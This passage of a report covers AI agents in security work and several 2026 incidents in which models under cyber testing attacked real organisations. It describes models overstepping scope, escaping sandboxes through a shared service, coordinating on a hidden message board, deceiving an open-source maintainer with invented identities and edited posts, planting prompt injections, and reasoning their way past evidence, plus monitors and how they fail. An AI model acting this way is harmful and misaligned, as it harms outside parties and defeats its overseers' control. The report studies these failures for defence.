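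GPT-4o grades the answers, and the researchers agreed with all 163 grades they checked by hand. But the grading is generous. If an agent names two accounts and one is right, the answer counts as correct. That is reasonable when an analyst will look at both accounts, but naming the wrong account would be a serious error if the agent could lock accounts itself.

### First scores and newer ones

In the first version of the paper, o4-mini scored highest, averaging 0.368 points per question. The average across all models was 0.249. In the 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 0.606. That model dates from November 2025, so current models would probably do better.

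When Microsoft (2025) announced the benchmark, it also highlighted a score of 56.3%. GPT-4o, a much older model, reached that level with worked examples in its prompt and up to three attempts at each question. But the agent tried again only when the scoring showed its answer was wrong, and a real analyst wouldn't have that feedback.

Much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant records. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the tables, 0.459 with only the alert tables, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. The raw-log score is the best indication of how well it would investigate an attack that the company's detection software had missed.

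*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models on 31 questions from a public competition in log investigation. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, but it earned 50.0% without access to the logs, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training. Claude Fable 5's result is more convincing because it earned 88.4% with the logs and only 14.6% without them. Making more tool calls didn't guarantee a better score. Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and earned 73.0%.

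### Three queries and a misspelt field

A GPT-4o run that Wu and colleagues print in full shows two ways a query can fail. The agent first used a column name that didn't exist, and the database returned an error. After looking up the right name, the agent searched for a login at an exact second and got no results. It widened the search to the whole day and found the login.

In this invented case, the agent is less careful. Someone logged in to Maria's company email account at 03:12 from a country where she had never logged in before. She may be travelling, or someone may have stolen her password. A thief would probably change the mailbox settings, for example to forward her email, so the agent plans to look for such changes. Unlike the database in ExCyTIn-Bench, this company's search tool gives no error when a query names a field that doesn't exist.

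| Query, in simplified form | Result | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| `logins: user = "maria", last 30 days` | 42 records, 41 of them from her home city | This login is unusual |
| `logins: address = the new address` | 1 record | No other account is involved |
| `mailbox_changes: user_name = "maria", after 03:12` | 0 records | Nobody changed her mailbox, so she is probably travelling |

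The agent closes the alert, but its third query used the wrong field name. In the table of mailbox changes, the field is called `username`, without the underscore. With the correct name, the query would have returned a record from 03:19, when someone set up a rule to forward all of Maria's email to an outside address.

This is a misread output. The search tool correctly reported that no record had "maria" in a field called `user_name`, but the agent took this to mean that nothing had happened.

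The agent could expose the error by removing the name and time from its query and searching for any record that has a `user_name` field. If the table holds 5,000 records and the search still returns none, the field name is wrong, and looking at one record will show the right one. The harness could run this check automatically after every empty result.

A short calculation shows how much the spelling matters. Suppose that theft and travel seem equally likely at first, that a thief changes the mailbox settings 80% of the time, and that a traveller never does. If a correctly spelt query finds nothing, the chance of theft falls from 50% to

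0.2 / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

The misspelt query finds nothing in either case, so the chance stays at 50%.

### How often agents close real attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1. The agents had to close or escalate each of 1,247 alerts from a recorded simulation, 225 of which came from an attack. Each version wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

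The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search found something. Some of this difference may arise because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. But 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one of the five versions, so the evidence was usually available.

Agents that treat an empty result as reassuring are usually right, which makes the habit easy to miss. Across the five versions, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Agents missed another 391 attacks in investigations that did find records, so handling empty results better would prevent only some of the misses.

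Asking the agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. One version corrected 25 wrong decisions during review but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system in which ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. A planner model proposes a verdict, a second model challenges it, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a complete enough search.

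AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. The planner seems to contribute most to this result. In a smaller test, the planner alone caught as many attacks as the full system, and the other two models mainly reduced false alarms. The results also come from a narrow test, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

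In a second simulation, AIDA missed one attack alert because it searched for a web address that appeared only once. The search returned the original alert but none of the related activity. A check for empty results wouldn't have caught this because the query returned a record.

### Agents that can also respond

Once an agent has found an attack, it may also have to help stop it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten hacked machines and asked for a report and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 72.4%, but no model found and planned repairs for every problem on any machine. All the models were worse at planning repairs than at finding problems, because they tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest.

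Those agents only wrote plans. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let four models carry out containment, which means limiting an attack's spread. In each of 40 simulated incidents, a model had up to 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails while the attack continued. The model could isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first action |
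|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

A wrong action could be isolating a healthy machine, blocking a harmless domain or resetting an innocent user's account. Barnes counts the three together, so the share of incidents in which a model isolated a healthy machine could be lower. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against other targets too. Each model took about half or more of its actions before looking up trusted evidence about the target.

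Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes. But much of its advantage came from acting less often. It took a wrong action in 72% of the incidents where it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2 and 77% for Gemini 3.

The test may have encouraged the models to act, because their instructions listed every containment tool with examples. All four models are also about a year old. The incidents also contained prompt injections. The most effective kind, written to fit the situation, influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases. An attacker could use such an injection to make a company's agent shut down a healthy server.

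### The cost of a false alarm

An agent that wrongly escalates an alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but one that wrongly isolates a server cuts off everyone who depends on it. If an agent makes 20 mistaken escalations a day and each takes ten minutes to review, analysts lose a little over three hours, whereas 20 mistaken containment actions could disconnect 20 machines.

The evidence an agent needs before acting therefore depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised, L the damage that isolating it now would prevent, and C the cost of isolating it if it is healthy. Acting makes sense when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

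p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that isolating a compromised machine at once would prevent $20,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating a spare laptop costs $200, a probability of just over 1% that it is compromised is enough to justify isolating it. If wrongly isolating the payment server costs $80,000, the agent should be more than 80% sure that the server is compromised.

Escalating an alert by mistake usually does the least harm, so escalation should require the least evidence. Closing an alert should require more because nobody may look at it again, and so should isolating an important machine, because a mistake there does immediate harm. A harness could enforce this by rejecting any containment action without a trusted record about the target, and by holding disruptive ones until a person approves them. OpenSec measured whether the models looked for such a record but didn't require one.

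### Hugging Face's blocked analysis

In July 2026, defenders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were investigating a break-in by AI agents, which turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. A language model that sorts the company's alerts had helped to detect them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a different problem, which the team ran into when it tried to analyse the attack.

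The team had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and wanted language models to help reconstruct them. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Such guardrails can include a cyber classifier, a separate filter that detects and blocks dangerous security requests.

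The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Analysis agents using the model worked out the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, but it doesn't report how many mistakes the agents made. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

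Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it, before an attack happens. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Filters don't block all defensive work. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its 93 log investigations but refused 106 of 117 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of the investigations and in all 117 of the challenge attempts. Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands, so they may have looked more like the challenges to a filter.

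Providers can also relax the limits for verified customers. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, although the researchers warn that other conditions may have changed between the runs. Defenders who want to rely on this would also need to get verified before an attack.

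## Anthropic's cyber tests of 2026: real systems taken for simulated ones

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July 2026, the company began searching the records of its security tests, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic published the first account a week later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident and withdrew part of the July explanation.

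### The set-up

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges built by an outside evaluator, Irregular. Claude received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a flag from a target machine. The prompt falsely described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed that a configuration error had left a route to the internet open. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

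The models had their normal safety training but ran without the cyber classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its released models, as is standard in such tests. The classifiers would have blocked the attacks, but they would also have blocked the tests themselves, because they react to the instructions for an offensive exercise.

### How rare were the incidents?

The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a break-in:

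141,006 / 6 ≈ 23,500

The six runs amount to about one in 23,500 of the security test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. That total includes runs in which Claude never looked beyond its assigned target, so the rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack an outside party once it has found a way onto the internet and can't solve its task. The six runs also weren't independent, because four were repeats of one test and hit the same company.

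The count was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained the fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate of about one in 69 million looks better mainly because the larger search included so many transcripts in which nobody had asked Claude to attack anything.

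### Opus 4.7: a real company with a familiar name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a made-up company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with an almost identical name.

Claude recognised that the website was real, and later described the 433 people in its database as real users. But it mistakenly treated the site as part of the challenge because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. Claude downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted an account, stopping only when the site's server stopped responding. In the other three runs, Claude also recognised at some point that the system was real, and carried on.

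The site's database already contained accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. If so, earlier intrusions may have made a real company look more like part of an exercise.

The researchers later paused the recorded run at various points and asked Claude about its situation. It said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When they asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't allowed. They also replayed parts of the run with small changes to what Claude saw:

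| Change | Replays in which Claude acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the site was real made almost no difference, because Claude had already accepted that. Evidence about permission made a large one.

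### Mythos 5: back into the simulation

Claude Mythos 5 planned to win its challenge by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Early in the run, it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it wrote that publishing the package on the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay".

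It then dismissed the problem because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, and took the computers' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the scene. The authorities and the date were both genuine.

Claude kept encountering evidence that the systems were real. It needed an email address to open an account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It took hundreds of actions trying to get them, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a number. Few exercises would require any of this. When automated scanners began installing the finished package, Claude described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

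PyPI removed the package within an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of the systems leaked login details, which Claude used to get into a company's live database. Claude did not stop on its own and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

The model could recognise this evidence. When the researchers showed each tool output to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the run, it classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, Claude clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

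### The research model: a late stop

The third model was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real.

A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook machines near its old target for those of other competitors, and broke into one company's systems. After seeing the company's name, it finally concluded that the company was real and out of scope, and stopped.

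In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign, since the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. The September replays made it look more like luck. Starting from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

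But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has found an excuse once may reuse it indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is more accurate.

A simple instruction worked much better. It let the model end a task without penalty if a technical fault had made the task impossible. When the researchers replayed the run with this instruction, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

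An agent that has no working way to quit a task can go on to cause harm, as happened in the January incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but an error in the harness made the command fail, and it tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

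### Why the evidence didn't correct the premise

Mythos 5 and the research model both misread real outputs because the people running the test had told them something false. The false statement resembles the invented version number "2.6.0" in the earlier example, but it was in the history from the start and carried the operator's authority.

A few strong observations can be enough to overturn a prompt's statement that the model is in a simulation. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure of this, so the odds are 99 to 1. An observation that is ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation changes the odds to 99 to 10. After three independent observations of that strength, the odds are 99 to 1,000, and the model should be about 91% sure that the internet is real.

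Practice networks complicate this because their designers want them to look real. If a convincing login page is only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a practice network, seeing twenty such pages raises the probability that the network is real to just 6%. A model should therefore give such details little weight, and give much more to evidence that is very hard to fake, such as an exact certificate match or a whole internet of working services. Mythos 5 tended to treat both as signs of an elaborate simulation. If a model interprets every sign of reality that way, no observation can correct its mistake.

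The model's own earlier output probably added to the problem. The history of the run filled up with statements that the internet was simulated, and a fresh copy without that history interpreted the same outputs much more accurately. The gap was smaller for the research model, which treated 31% of the evidence from its testing period as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

Anthropic also found what it calls a "momentum effect". Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading it.

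Even so, a more accurate belief might not have been enough to stop the model. As Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence, but an outright statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original plan.

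In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. This response was typical. When researchers challenged it after it had admitted some chance of harm, it claimed to be certain there was none in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Under the previous section's rule for containment actions, a 5% chance of attacking strangers is far too high when the only benefit is capturing a flag in an exercise.

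### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The company argued that it had given the models false information, had not defined the scope of the attack, and had asked them to attack. The models used basic techniques, pursued no goals of their own, and never deliberately tried to escape. A properly sealed environment would have prevented every incident.

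The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also traces the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four tests. That explains why the models could reach the internet in each test, but not why they responded so differently once they had.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements. It now described two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It was most worried about Mythos 5, whose assessment of its situation it called "not only biased but also negligent".

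The strongest evidence for this view is that other models behave differently in the same situation. When the researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The newer models aren't always better, since Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours.

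In new simulated challenges whose only solution lay outside the scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they also said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

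Training seems to have contributed as well. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that teach a model to respect limits, including impossible tasks that reward it only for accepting failure. The company released a version trained without these tasks, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found that version more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In later experiments, adding a broader set of such tasks reduced biased reasoning, though the researchers found no single root cause.

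It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that it was on the real internet. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers said its answer would stay private, and 13% of the time otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity also gave weak signs of doubts that it hadn't written down, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

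The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but the replays suggest that it probably doesn't explain everything they did next. Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. METR agreed in September to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

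Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, so their review can't settle what happened in the four incidents.

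### Checking that a test matches its description

The organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic took months to find the earliest ones. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed Anthropic's review but found the apparent lack of live monitoring concerning. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

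Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company changed in August:

| Missing safeguard | New practice |
|---|---|
| A check of every route to the internet | Evaluators verify the isolation before each evaluation. They also have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision. |
| A stated scope | Every prompt gives the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. |
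| A check that the task is possible | Evaluators confirm that each challenge has a solution. |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. It ends a run that breaks the scope and alerts a person. |
| Checks on outside partners | Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. |

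The isolation check has to cover the whole environment. In the Opus 4.7 test, the agent's container had direct internet access, but the research model reached the internet through the practice targets. A check run only from the agent's container could have missed the route through the targets. The harness could instead have every machine try to contact an outside address that the evaluator controls, and not start the test if any machine succeeds.

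A target can stop working during a run, so checking at the start that the task is possible isn't enough. The research model's target was working when the run began but shut down a day later, and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. A harness that kept checking the target could have ended both runs before the model searched elsewhere.

Anthropic also tells evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. If a claim turns out to be false, the model has to work out what else might be false, whereas an instruction applies whatever the model finds. Instructions also help when a test needs internet access. AISI had deliberately allowed access in a separate case, covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the momentum effect suggests that a model can become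 less likely to follow an instruction over a long run, so the limit also needs to be enforced from outside the model.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before the harness carries them out, ends the task and alerts a person. In later trials on the incident transcripts, the company's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

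Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. But without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the research model's attack, which it caught only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

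## The AISI and OpenAI incidents of July 2026: hard tasks and actions outside the scope

In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error connected the models to the internet. In July 2026, agents in separate tests by OpenAI and the UK testing body AISI also acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, but they broke through the barrier. In both cases, some agents were working on tasks that were impossible or that they believed were impossible.

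### AISI: an open connection and no stated limits

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, which came out on 4 August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions:

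| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a split this lopsided against Mythos 5 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

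That agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left prompt injections for developers' AI coding assistants.

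The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

Several of AISI's choices made this possible. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgment quickly enough. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI didn't instruct the agents in its prompts to keep away from outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because it had thought that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions.

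Some prompts also contained a mistake that misled the agent into believing that every solution lay outside the scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the scope. The search for shortcuts also wasn't new. A week before the alarm, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

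On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test while it ran, so it noticed only when an agent did something that would look suspicious on any network.

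### Telling the model that its target was real

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent wrote during the incident that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it treated the developers it was contacting as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 had made a similar mistake in Anthropic's tests.

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced the model's history with a summary, as harnesses do when the context window fills up. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns,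 while software simulated the tool results so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope.

Once Mythos 5 had about four of the 16 added pieces of information, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it went ahead with the attack in every replay.

Next, the researchers kept the 16 additions and inserted a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which the researchers find concerning. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, the ban had a much larger effect than all the added facts combined. Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Stating the limits explicitly therefore helps, but evaluators should expect some runs to break them.

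The researchers see signs of motivated reasoning, which is much the same fault as the biased reasoning Anthropic described. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file isn't evidence either way. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

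Alternatively, the model's alignment training may have worked for direct questions but carried over poorly to long, difficult tasks. The researchers couldn't test this without details of the training. Their evidence also depends heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which is hard to verify.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

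Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### The same behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios

To see how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers checked whether the model turned to attacking outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source software. The right-hand column gives the main reason found in each model's reasoning when it did not complete an attack.

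| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
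| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it predicted the attack would be difficult. It might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often filled its context window, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at noticing when someone is checking their behaviour.

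In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on a real network, so its 32% attack rate is a poor estimate of how often it would attack there. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model in the table.

### OpenAI: separate sandboxes with one shared service

OpenAI's incident took place during ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is given a known software flaw and must develop a working exploit and capture a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber classifiers, and each agent had its own sandbox with no direct route to the internet.

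The agents needed to install software packages. All the sandboxes got these from one internal service, Artifactory, so that they wouldn't have to contact public sites. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents could leave text in Artifactory for other agents to find, and they discovered previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through it. An egress control on a sandbox offers little protection if the sandbox can reach a service with internet access.

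Two models took part. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs had appeared in May, during training:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent that lacks a file leaves a note in the shared service asking others for it. Other agents find such notes and add their own, and a message board develops. |
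| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. An internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual scanning. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and see the message board, but the on-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service crash. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator control of it, take it offline and rebuild it with tighter access. |
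| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume. Within about a day, agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect the agents with the break-in. OpenAI stops the test and informs Hugging Face. |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The tool detected the activity and the responders correctly identified its source, so the failure was in deciding what to do next. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

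Rebuilding the service removed the agents' notes, but training had already taught the research model to use such channels. Part of its training took place while the first board existed. OpenAI's later review found that agents in training had sometimes improvised ways to communicate, and that training had reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents were not meant to share, became much more common. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) also reports that the agents rebuilt their board by another method after OpenAI deleted it.

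### How 1,200 agents worked together

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

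The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

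The group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done. For instance, some agents set up automatic messages to report to the board after their runs ended. But agents sometimes conflicted over shared resources.

These agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and, unlike Mythos 5, didn't need to believe that their target was simulated. They joined because they thought the attack would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents active on the board around that time, more than 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

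An agent receives a message from another agent as one more observation, so a request to join an attack can work much like a prompt injection, even when the sender is a copy of the same model. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

The agents used login details that others had exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 production workers, the server programs that process datasets for the site. They took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its own customers' data.

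### Unsolved tasks and persistence

Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Even if agents discussed every one of the 198 unsolved tasks, the board covered only about 15 of the other 700.

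Some of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. A program can have a real flaw that an attacker can't use to do what the task asks, and the ExploitGym paper had warned that this might be true of some tasks.

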